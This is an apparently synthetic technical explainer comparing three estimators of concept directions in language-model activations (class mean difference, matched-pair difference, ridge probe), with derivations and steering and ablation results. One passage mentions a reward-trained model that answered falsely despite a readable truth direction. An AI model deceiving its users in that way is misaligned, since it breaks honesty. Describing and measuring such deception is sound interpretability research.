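# Class mean difference, matched-pair difference and ridge probe as estimators of a concept direction

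## What a concept direction is and the three ways to estimate it

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's activation space that researchers take to represent one concept, such as truth or positive sentiment. Projecting the network's activations onto the vector indicates whether the concept is present, and editing the activations along the vector can change what the network does. Researchers have to estimate the vector from examples, and they mostly do so in one of three ways: subtracting one class mean from another, averaging the differences within matched pairs, or fitting a linear probe with a ridge penalty. The three methods give nearly the same vector on some data but different vectors on other data, where researchers have to choose one.

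### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. The running total at a given layer and token position is the activation, written $h$. It is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Researchers hope that directions in this $d$-dimensional space correspond to concepts a person could name, even though the individual numbers may not.

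The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the hypothesis's appeal to word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that one vector encodes gender across the vocabulary. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature, and it looks false. The survey lists days of the week lying on a circle in two language models, and numbers lying on a spiral in three. Many cases support the weak form, on which some features are directions, but success with one concept in one layer of one model doesn't show that the hypothesis holds elsewhere. A concept direction is therefore a working assumption that needs checking each time. Each estimator returns a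 vector whether or not the assumption holds, so getting one doesn't confirm it.

One example of a concept is the sentiment of a short review. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) generated film reviews from a template, using adjectives such as "incredible" in positive reviews and "horrible" in negative ones, and recorded the activation at the adjective. Suppose a researcher has such activations for 1,000 reviews, labelled $y=1$ if positive and $y=0$ if negative.

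### The estimators

The class mean difference needs two labelled groups and nothing else. Average the activations of the $n_1$ positive reviews, average those of the $n_0$ negative ones, and subtract:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1-\mu_0 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} h_i$$

The two groups can differ in size, and the reviews don't have to be matched across them. Sometimes there is no clean negative group. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), which looks for directions for habits such as backtracking in a chain of reasoning, describes the common fallback of subtracting the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the positive group. If the positive group is exactly the part of the dataset that has the concept, and makes up a share $\pi$ of it, the overall mean is $\pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)\mu_0$.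 The subtraction then leaves $(1-\pi)\Delta\mu$, which has the same direction as $\Delta\mu$ but is shorter.

The matched-pair difference asks more of the data. Every positive input needs a partner that differs from it only in the concept, for instance the same review with "horrible" in place of "incredible". With $n$ such pairs the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)$$

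Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They take the activation at the position of that letter. They reason that whatever the two prompts share cancels in the subtraction. When every example sits in exactly one pair, the matched-pair formula gives the same vector as the class mean difference, so any advantage has to come from how carefully the pairs are written. The name "mean difference" doesn't distinguish the two methods, because Panickssery and colleagues use it for their vector and Tigges and colleagues use it for the difference between two group means, without pairing.

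The ridge probe treats the problem as prediction. It is a linear regression of the label on the activation, with a penalty on long weight vectors:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\sum_i \left(w^\top h_i + b - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The direction is the weight vector $w$. The constant $b$ is not penalized and is not part of the direction. With 1,000 reviews and 4,096 coordinates, infinitely many weight vectors typically reproduce every training label exactly, but the penalty singles out one answer for each value of $\lambda$. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by fitting the probe at a range of values and keeping the one that best predicts labels on held-out data, meaning examples not used in the fitting. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026), Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ this way in 2024 when they looked for representations of space and time. Emneby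 and colleagues instead kept the value whose direction worked best when they intervened on the model. Two studies can therefore fit a ridge probe to the same data and get different vectors.

There is a worse ambiguity. In most of the literature "probe" without an adjective means a logistic probe, the weight vector of a logistic regression, which models the probability of the label as

$$P(y=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

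and maximises the likelihood of the labels instead of minimising squared error. The word "ridge" can turn up here too. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, propose "ridge-adaptive logistic probes", and these are logistic regressions with the same kind of penalty on the weights, $\lambda$ again coming from a validation split. They need the penalty for a reason of their own. If some hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, which is nearly the case for many sets of activations, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and there is no finite best answer without a penalty. In what follows "ridge probe" always means the linear regression, "logistic probe" always means the logistic regression, and each experiment comes with the kind it used.

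### Comparing two directions

The standard measure of agreement between two directions $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Length drops out. In a space of thousands of dimensions two random vectors have a cosine close to 0, so even a moderate value is a sign of something shared.

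How closely the logistic probe and the class mean difference agree varies with the concept and the model. For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine of 0.991 between the two directions in the first layer of GPT2-small, an early language model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the same two estimators for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine over layers was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 (an angle of about 37 degrees) in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

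Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.991, about eight degrees apart, are evidently not always interchangeable. When Tigges and colleagues used their GPT2-small directions to pick out strongly positive and negative tokens in ordinary web text, the logistic probe's picks were right 89% of the time and the mean difference's 80%. GPT-4 marked the picks, with only a cursory human check, so the nine-point gap deserves some caution.

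### Reading, steering and ablation

To read a concept from an activation $h$, we project it onto the direction $w$, which gives the score $w^\top h$. A good direction gives positive reviews higher scores than negative ones. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because it depends only on the ranking, it requires no threshold and stays the same when $w$ is multiplied by a positive factor.

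Steering is an addition. While the model runs, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction, and the continuations turned increasingly hostile while staying more or less coherent. The same push goes into every activation however much of the concept is already there, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) singles out.

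Studies score steering by how much it changes the model's behaviour, and they measure that change in several ways. Panickssery and colleagues used the probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour, averaged over 50 held-out questions. For corrigibility (here, consenting to changes in oneself) in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, that probability was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the same three numbers were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector did not raise the probability. They also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a fixed scale on which 0 means steering changed nothing and 1 means the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones.

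A stronger push also does more damage. Panickssery and colleagues saw text quality fall at large multipliers, and comparing two directions at the same $\alpha$ may simply favour the one that disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compare directions at equal side effect. They measure the side effect on neutral sentences as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push. This is a fairer test, though directions that disturb the model equally on neutral text may not do so on the task.

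Ablation is a projection followed by a subtraction. With $\hat v$ as the direction scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h-(\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v$$

which leaves every activation with a component of zero along $\hat v$ and touches nothing at right angles to it. The amount removed differs from one activation to the next, unlike the constant push in steering. The score is what the model loses. On one-sentence film reviews, removing the sentiment direction cost 76% of the above-chance accuracy that Tigges and colleagues measured; a model at 90% on a balanced two-way task would fall to about 60%. Another score is the share of answers that flip. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth direction at one layer flipped 18.1% of answers, against 0.7% for ablating a small set of random features. Without some such control it is hard to know how much of the loss comes from damage of any kind.

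### Where the methods came from

The probe came first, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017). They collected images of a concept such as stripes along with random images, trained a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector. They then took the slope of the network's output along that vector, which measures how an infinitesimal push in that direction would change the score for "zebra". Because a random set of images also yields a vector, they repeated the fit, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent results. Subramani and colleagues steered language models through their activations in 2022, and Turner and colleagues did so in 2023 by adding the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Contrastive activation addition,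 by Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky et al.), averages this difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark used the class mean difference as a probe for truth, which they called the "mass-mean probe", and compared it with logistic probes both as a classifier and as a way of changing the model's answers.

### Why a good reading is not enough

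A direction is causally effective if steering along it or ablating it changes the model's behaviour in the way expected for that concept. The two tests can disagree, because steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the model relies on that component, at least for the task used.

A high AUROC shows neither of these things. The researcher adds the readout from outside the network, and it can pick up any statistical trace in $h$, including traces that have no influence on any later layer. If the positive reviews in the sample happen to be longer, a direction that tracks length will score well above 0.5, but there is no reason to expect that pushing $h$ along it will make the model more cheerful. Cleaning up the data doesn't remove the problem, because $h$ can also contain a trace of sentiment itself that later layers don't use.

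In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered whether a statement was true with a perfect AUROC of 1.000. In the condition where one reward-trained version of the model answered falsely, adding the same direction to its activations left the share of truthful answers at zero at all four strengths in the first sweep. Those strengths were at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, so this result alone can't rule out an effect at higher strengths. Emneby and colleagues found a similar gap between reading and steering in a small transformer with a numerical target, where they measured reading by squared error. A linear regression with no penalty predicted held-out values about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe that steered best, but steering along the regression's direction had virtually no effect.

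Part of the explanation is that reading a concept and changing it call for different vectors, even in principle. A linear probe estimates the direction that best predicts the concept, which *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the "filter". A difference of means estimates the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, which the paper calls the "pattern". Both names follow earlier work in neuroimaging.

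## How the three estimators are related algebraically

The average matched-pair difference is exactly the class mean difference, Δμ. The ridge probe multiplies Δμ by an inverse covariance matrix, and the penalty λ controls how far this turns it. The ridge probe points along Δμ when λ is large, but can be tens of degrees away from it when λ is small.

### Why pairing drops out of the average

Take $m$ pairs in which every example appears exactly once. The average difference splits into two averages:

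$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}h_i^{+}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}h_i^{-}=\mu_1-\mu_0=\Delta\mu$$

The right-hand side does not depend on how the reviews are paired, so shuffling the negative reviews among the positive ones leaves the vector unchanged. Pairing therefore affects the estimate only through the choice of data. Writing a negative partner for each positive review gives the two classes the same films, the same lengths and most of the same words, and a class mean difference computed on those reviews benefits from this as much as the matched-pair difference does.

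With matched pairs, subtracting the class means and averaging the within-pair differences are the same calculation, and published papers use both descriptions without noting the equivalence. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, collected about 250 matched pairs of texts for each of 17 concepts and subtracted one class centroid from the other, so the pairing no longer appears in the formula. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, placed each of 64 birds on both a water and a land background, averaged the difference within each bird, and called the result a difference of means.

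The identity holds only if every example counts once. If one positive text appears in three pairs, the average counts it three times, and the result is a difference of weighted means. Rescaling individual differences before averaging also breaks the identity.

### What pairing does to the noise

Pairing does affect how much the vector would change with a fresh sample. Let $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ be the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations, and let $C$ be the covariance between the two members of a pair. One difference then has covariance $\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- - C - C^\top$, and averaging $m$ independent pairs divides this by $m$:

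$$\mathrm{Cov}(\widehat{\Delta\mu})=\frac{\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- - C - C^\top}{m}$$

For $m$ positives and $m$ negatives drawn independently, $C$ is zero, so any gain in precision from pairing comes from $C$. Suppose that each activation is the sum of its class mean, content shared by both members of the pair, and a remainder specific to the text. The shared content cancels in the subtraction. If it accounts for 80% of the variance in every direction, and both classes have covariance $\Sigma$, then $C=0.8\Sigma$ and the estimate has covariance $0.4\Sigma/m$. Independent samples would give $2\Sigma/m$, so reaching the same precision would take five times as many unpaired texts. If the partners have nothing in common, pairing does not improve precision. A negative $C$ would make the estimate noisier than one from independent samples.

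Because the two estimators are the same vector on paired texts, the class mean difference also has the smaller variance there. A researcher can get the error bar wrong by using the textbook formula for two independent groups, which leaves out $C$ and would overstate the variance fivefold in the example above. A bootstrap, which estimates the noise by redrawing the sample, should redraw whole pairs so that it also accounts for $C$.

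In a space of thousands of dimensions small errors add up. Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, let the number of dimensions grow while the sample size stays fixed, and found that the angle between the estimated and the true direction settles at

$$\arccos\sqrt{\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma_1^2/n_1+\sigma_0^2/n_0}}$$

Here $\delta^2$ is the squared length of the true gap divided by the number of dimensions, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the average variances per dimension in the two classes. If $\delta^2$ is a tenth of the variance in each class and there are 50 examples per class, the estimate is about 32 degrees off. With the variance of 50 pairs with 80% shared content, the same formula gives about 16 degrees.

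The theorem assumes that no handful of directions dominates the variance, which may well not hold for a language model's activations, so the numbers are only a guide. Jung also proves that, with equal groups and equal variances, the share of new examples classified correctly tends to 1 for any positive $\delta^2$, while the angle stays the same. A direction can therefore be well away from the true one and still classify almost perfectly, and this result doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

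### The ridge direction

We divide the whole sum that the ridge probe minimises by the number of examples $n$, so that the penalty can be compared with a covariance matrix. From here on, λ means the penalty per example.

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b=\bar y-w^\top\bar h$, where the bars denote averages over all the data. What remains is a regression of centred labels on centred activations. Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

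$$(\Sigma_T+\lambda I)\,w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(y_i-\bar y)$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the total covariance of the activations, ignoring labels. The deviations $h_i-\bar h$ sum to zero, so the $\bar y$ part of the right-hand side vanishes and only the positive examples contribute. They contribute $\pi(\mu_1-\bar h)$, with $\pi$ the share of positives. Since $\bar h=\pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)\mu_0$, this equals $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu$, and so

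$$w=\pi(1-\pi)\,(\Sigma_T+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Many papers write the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ in place of $\Sigma_T$. The two matrices can look very different, because the total covariance includes the gap between the classes:

$$\Sigma_T=\Sigma_W+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$$

Yet the direction is the same. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after adding a term of the form $c\,uu^\top$. With $A=\Sigma_W+\lambda I$, $c=\pi(1-\pi)$ and $u=\Delta\mu$, it yields

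$$(A+c\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top)^{-1}\Delta\mu=\frac{A^{-1}\Delta\mu}{1+c\,\Delta\mu^\top A^{-1}\Delta\mu}$$

Multiplying both sides by $A+c\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$ confirms it. The denominator is a positive number, so it changes the length of the vector and nothing else. Hence

$$w\;\propto\;(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Jung states this equivalence for every positive penalty. Statisticians call the right-hand side regularised linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that predates the probing of language models.

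The coding of the labels doesn't matter either. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) derives the result with labels of +1 and −1, and *Hierarchical clustered multiclass discriminant analysis via cross-validation* (2021) uses $1/n_1$ and $-1/n_0$. The free constant $b$ absorbs any shift in the labels, and rescaling the labels only rescales $w$. Class balance can change the ridge direction, though not the expected Δμ, if one class is more spread out than the other, because $\Sigma_W$ is the average of the two class covariances weighted by class size.

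To see what the inverse does, write Δμ in terms of the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_W$, the perpendicular axes along which within-class variation is uncorrelated. If the variance along axis $k$ is $e_k$, the ridge probe's coordinate there is

$$w_k\propto\frac{\Delta\mu_k}{e_k+\lambda}$$

Up to an overall scale, the ridge probe divides the class mean difference along each principal axis of the within-class covariance by the variance on that axis plus the penalty λ. This shrinks the difference on high-variance axes relative to low-variance ones. When the variance is well below λ, the divisor is close to λ, so the probe scales all such axes by about the same factor.

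The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker, who steer models along this family of directions, measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. τ was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. A penalty of 1 would be 100τ in the Llama model, enough to move the probe well towards the mean difference, but would have almost no effect in the Gemma model. The effect of λ also depends on sample size if the software minimises the sum of squared errors without dividing by $n$. The penalty per example then shrinks as $n$ grows, so doubling the data without changing λ moves the probe away from Δμ.

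### The limits of the penalty

As λ grows, $\Sigma_W$ becomes negligible next to $\lambda I$. The inverse is then close to $I/\lambda$, and the direction tends to Δμ.

If $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse, the ridge probe approaches $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ as λ shrinks to zero. This limit is the Fisher discriminant, which maximises the variance of the scores between classes relative to their variance within classes. It can still be a poor estimate. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) motivates the penalty by noting that the inverse is unstable and the classifier deteriorates when the number of dimensions is of the same order as the number of examples.

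Probing studies often have fewer examples than dimensions. For the 1,000 reviews in 4,096 dimensions, the deviations of the examples from their own class means span at most 998 dimensions. $\Sigma_W$ is zero in all the others and has no inverse. Split Δμ into its components along the axes with positive variance and a remainder $r$ at right angles to all of them. With $v_k$ as the unit vector along axis $k$, a formula of Sadeghi and Becker's then gives the ridge direction, up to length, as

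$$r+\sum_{k:\,e_k>0}\frac{\lambda\,\Delta\mu_k}{\lambda+e_k}\,v_k$$

As λ goes to zero, the sum vanishes and the limit is $r$, the part of Δμ outside the span of the within-class deviations, rather than the Fisher discriminant. This holds if $r$ is nonzero, as it normally is because the space has many more dimensions than the deviations span.

This limiting direction is perpendicular to every within-class deviation in the training data, so all the positive reviews get one identical score and all the negative reviews get another. This is called maximal data piling. Jung shows it in measurements of 2,530 genes from 56 lung cancer patients, where all the patients with the same subtype of the disease fall on a single point. Training accuracy is perfect by construction, so it is not evidence of accuracy on new patients.

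Some software handles a singular $\Sigma_W$ with a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix where possible and returns zero elsewhere. This discards the part of Δμ that the ridge limit keeps, so the two directions are perpendicular. In a simulation by Jung with 50 training examples per class and 800 uncorrelated features, the pseudoinverse direction misclassified about 40% of new examples, while a direction between the extremes, chosen by cross-validation, misclassified about 25%. When a paper's data have more dimensions than examples, "Fisher discriminant" could therefore mean either of the two perpendicular directions.

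### A two-dimensional example

Let the activations have two coordinates, with

$$\Delta\mu=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The concept moves the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, but within each class the two coordinates rise and fall together. Inverting the two-by-two matrix gives

$$(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}1+\lambda\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

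and the angle to Δμ is the arctangent of $0.8/(1+\lambda)$. If both classes are Gaussian, the score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one is Gaussian with mean $w^\top\Delta\mu$ and variance $2w^\top\Sigma_W w$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma_W w}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

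| Estimator | Direction | Angle to Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (1, −0.8) | 38.7° | 0.991 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (2, −0.8) | 21.8° | 0.975 |
| Ridge, λ = 9 | (10, −0.8) | 4.6° | 0.934 |
| Class mean difference | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.921 |

The second coordinate alone carries no information about the concept, but it is correlated with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. With classes of equal size and a threshold halfway between the means, the error rate falls from 15.9% along Δμ to 4.8% along the Fisher discriminant, the lowest rate any classifier can reach for these classes.

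Steering with the Fisher discriminant would lower the second coordinate, even though the concept does not affect that coordinate. Whether this does harm depends on how later layers use the coordinate, which the algebra does not describe.

The total covariance gives the same direction here. With classes of equal size, $\Sigma_T$ has a variance of 2 in the first coordinate and otherwise equals $\Sigma_W$, and $\Sigma_T^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is again proportional to $(1,-0.8)$. It is shorter than $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ by a factor of 3.8, which is the Sherman–Morrison denominator.

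Activations from language models can have this geometry. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects positive and negative activations onto the line through the two class means and shows a case where the classes overlap considerably, even though a linear classifier separates them fairly well. In such a case, the mean difference is a poor direction for detecting the concept, and adjusting for covariance could help.

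### Standardised features and logistic probes

Many researchers standardise each coordinate before fitting, dividing it by its standard deviation. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of those standard deviations. The gap in standardised units is $D^{-1}\Delta\mu$. After fitting there, the researcher has to divide by $D$ again to express the probe in terms of the original activations. The result is

$$w\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda D^2)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

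which penalises each coordinate in proportion to its variance. If $\Sigma_W$ is invertible the small-λ limit is the same as before. The large-λ limit is different: it is $D^{-2}\Delta\mu$, no longer Δμ.

Standardising the coordinates can change the ridge direction substantially. Suppose two coordinates have the same gap of 1 but standard deviations of 1 and 10. The class mean difference weights them equally, while $D^{-2}\Delta\mu$ is $(1, 0.01)$, about 44 degrees away. A heavily penalised ridge probe therefore approximates the class mean difference only if the researcher did not standardise. If the researcher standardises and then steers with the weights without converting them back, the vector added at large penalties is close to $D^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which differs from both.

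If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the logistic probe tends to the Fisher discriminant as the data grow without limit, just as unpenalised linear regression does. Under a very strong penalty, it also tends to the direction of Δμ. The weights are then close to zero, the predicted probability is close to π for every example, and the gradient that sets the direction is the sum of $(y_i-\pi)h_i$, which is proportional to Δμ. At intermediate penalties, its direction generally differs from the ridge probe's. Sadeghi and Becker point out that when there are more dimensions than examples and the classes are separable, a logistic probe with a vanishing penalty tends to the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the closest examples of the two classes. This direction generally differs from the data-piling limit of the ridge probe.

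A cosine near 1 between a logistic probe and the class mean difference, such as the 0.991 that Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment, can arise because the within-class variation is nearly the same in every direction or because the penalty is strong. A published cosine is hard to interpret without knowing the penalty and how the features were scaled.

### Continuum regression

The ridge path joins a vector that predicts the label to a vector that also takes account of how much the activations vary. Stone and Brooks described a longer path in 1990, under the name continuum regression, that runs on to the first principal component, the direction of greatest overall variance. In the notation of Fel and colleagues, it picks the unit vector $v$ that maximises

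$$J_\gamma(v)=R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma,\qquad \gamma\ge 0$$

where $R^2(v)$ is the squared correlation between the score $v^\top h$ and the label, and $V(v)=v^\top\Sigma_T v$ is the variance of the score. The exponent γ sets how much variance counts.

At γ = 0 the objective measures only prediction, and the maximiser is the least-squares direction, which is the Fisher discriminant when there is enough data. At γ = 1 the maximiser is the class mean difference, because the covariance between score and label is $\pi(1-\pi)\,v^\top\Delta\mu$. Dividing the square of this covariance by the variances of the score and the label gives the squared correlation, and multiplying by the score variance $V(v)$ leaves $\pi(1-\pi)(v^\top\Delta\mu)^2$. Among unit vectors, this is largest when $v$ points along Δμ. As γ goes to infinity, the label no longer affects the solution, and the maximiser tends to the first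 principal component.

Jung proves that, apart from a degenerate case, every direction on this path has the ridge form $(\Sigma_T+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$ for some λ. Values of γ between 0 and 1 correspond to positive penalties, and λ goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. For γ above 1, λ is negative and rises towards minus the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_T$ as γ increases. A ridge fit would not use a negative penalty, but the formula still holds.

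In the two-dimensional example with equal classes, λ = 1 corresponds to a γ of about 0.43 and λ = 9 to about 0.83. The first principal component is tilted 29 degrees from Δμ towards the shared noise, whereas the Fisher discriminant is tilted away from the noise. The first principal component has an AUROC of 0.83, the lowest on the path.

Papers parameterize the criterion differently. *Functional continuum regression* (2019) gives the original criterion with a parameter α, which is 0 for least squares, ½ for partial least squares, and approaches 1 for principal components. It converts to γ by $\gamma=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Partial least squares is a regression method whose first component points along the covariance between activation and label, which is the direction of Δμ when there are two classes.

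The best point for prediction is usually inside the range. In Jung's real datasets, which don't involve language models, cross-validation gave values of γ between 0.2 and 2.19. We can't infer from this which point changes a model's behaviour most.

### Graded labels

Some concepts come in degrees. A review can have one to five stars, and splitting the stars into two classes throws information away. The ridge derivation goes through as before with a numerical label, except that $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu$ becomes the covariance between activation and label:

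$$w=(\Sigma_T+\lambda I)^{-1}c,\qquad c=\frac1n\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)(y_i-\bar y)$$

As the ridge penalty grows, the probe's direction tends to $c$, so $c$ is the natural counterpart of the class mean difference. If the five ratings are equally common, $c$ is proportional to $2(\mu_5-\mu_1)+(\mu_4-\mu_2)$, where $\mu_g$ is the mean activation of reviews with $g$ stars. The three-star mean has zero weight, and the one- and five-star means have twice the weight of the two- and four-star means. If the five means lie in order on a straight line, $c$ points along that line, as does the difference between any two of them. If they lie on a curve, the direction of a two-class mean difference depends on where the ratings are split.

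The Sherman–Morrison step also applies here, because $\Sigma_T$ equals the covariance left after regressing the activations on the label, plus $cc^\top$ divided by the variance of the label. Using either covariance matrix therefore gives the same ridge direction. This result covers the ridge probes of Emneby and colleagues, which had a numeric target.

Three or more unordered classes require more than one direction, because the differences between their means no longer form a single vector. Jung's link between the continuum and ridge regression also no longer holds. *Hierarchical clustered multiclass discriminant analysis via cross-validation* proves that ridge regression can still recover the discriminant directions if one constructs a suitable numerical label for each direction.

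### Estimators that do use the pairs

An ordinary ridge probe fitted to paired data ignores the pairing, since each activation enters as a separate example. One can instead fit the regression to the differences $d_i=h_i^+-h_i^-$, asking every difference to have a score of 1 and leaving out the constant:

$$\min_w\;\frac1m\sum_i\left(w^\top d_i-1\right)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The same steps give $w\propto(\Sigma_d+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_d=\Sigma_++\Sigma_--C-C^\top$ is the covariance of the differences. At a large penalty, $w$ again points along $\Delta\mu$. At a small penalty, it can differ greatly from the ordinary ridge probe, because $\Sigma_d$ excludes the variance from content that the two members of a pair share.

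In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the noise has a part shared by both texts in a pair, which adds the same random amount with variance 0.8 to both coordinates, and a part specific to each text, with variance 0.2 in each coordinate and no correlation between them. The total covariance is the $\Sigma_W$ from before, and the shared part is again 80% of the variance. Subtracting partners removes the shared part and leaves $\Sigma_d=0.4I$. Ridge regression on the differences then gives the direction of Δμ for every λ, while ordinary ridge regression on the same activations turns away from it by up to 38.7 degrees.

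Δμ and the Fisher discriminant are both valid, but for different tasks. Δμ correctly identifies which member of a matched pair has the concept 99.9% of the time, and the Fisher discriminant does so 99.3% of the time. For two unrelated texts, the figures are 92.1% for Δμ and 99.1% for the Fisher discriminant. A probe trained on matched-pair differences doesn't learn to cancel variation in content, because its training data contains none. It would therefore be a poor choice for monitoring ordinary text, which doesn't come in matched pairs.

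Another option is the first principal component of the differences, which Zou and colleagues used in 2023 to read concepts from language models. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) tests it on an idealised case in which every pair differs by the same vector $v^*$. The mean difference is then $v^*$, but the usual principal component, computed after subtracting the mean, is undefined because the differences have no variance. Without that subtraction, the method finds $v^*$ in this case, but it can still miss the mean difference when the differences vary widely in another direction. For example, suppose the differences have mean $(1,0)$ and uncorrelated coordinates with variances 0.25 and 4. The average squares of the coordinates are 1.25 and 4, so the principal component lies along the second coordinate, at right angles to the mean difference.

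Matched pairs also make it possible to check whether the examples share a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computes the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. Consistently high values mean that the pairs agree on a direction, whereas widely scattered values mean that the average combines several directions. Unpaired groups don't allow this check, because their class means can be the same in both cases.

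Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, start from a statistical model of the pairs. They scale each difference to length 1, giving $u_i=d_i/\lVert d_i\rVert$, and treat these as draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\theta^\top u}$, where θ is the central direction and κ sets how tightly the draws cluster around it. The log-likelihood depends on θ only through $\kappa\,\theta^\top\sum_i u_i$. For a unit vector θ, that is largest when θ points along the sum, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the direction is

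$$\hat\theta\propto\sum_i\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

The normalised average gives every pair equal weight, whereas the plain average gives more weight to pairs with longer differences. For two pairs with differences $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$, the plain average points 72 degrees away from the first difference and the normalised average 45 degrees. Equal weighting protects against a few pairs that differ a lot for unrelated reasons, but it also gives full weight to pairs that barely differ, where the direction may be mostly noise. A second version measures the lengths after transforming the differences with the model's token embeddings. This changes the weights, but the version still sums the original differences, so unlike the ridge probe it does not adjust the sum for covariance.

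Nguyen and Leng found that the normalised and plain averages were nearly the same in practice. They compared them for truthfulness, using six question-answer pairs, and for utility (which of two scenarios is more pleasant), using 20 to 1,000 pairs. Both versions of their estimator were much closer to the plain mean difference than any of the three was to the principal component, especially from the middle layers on.

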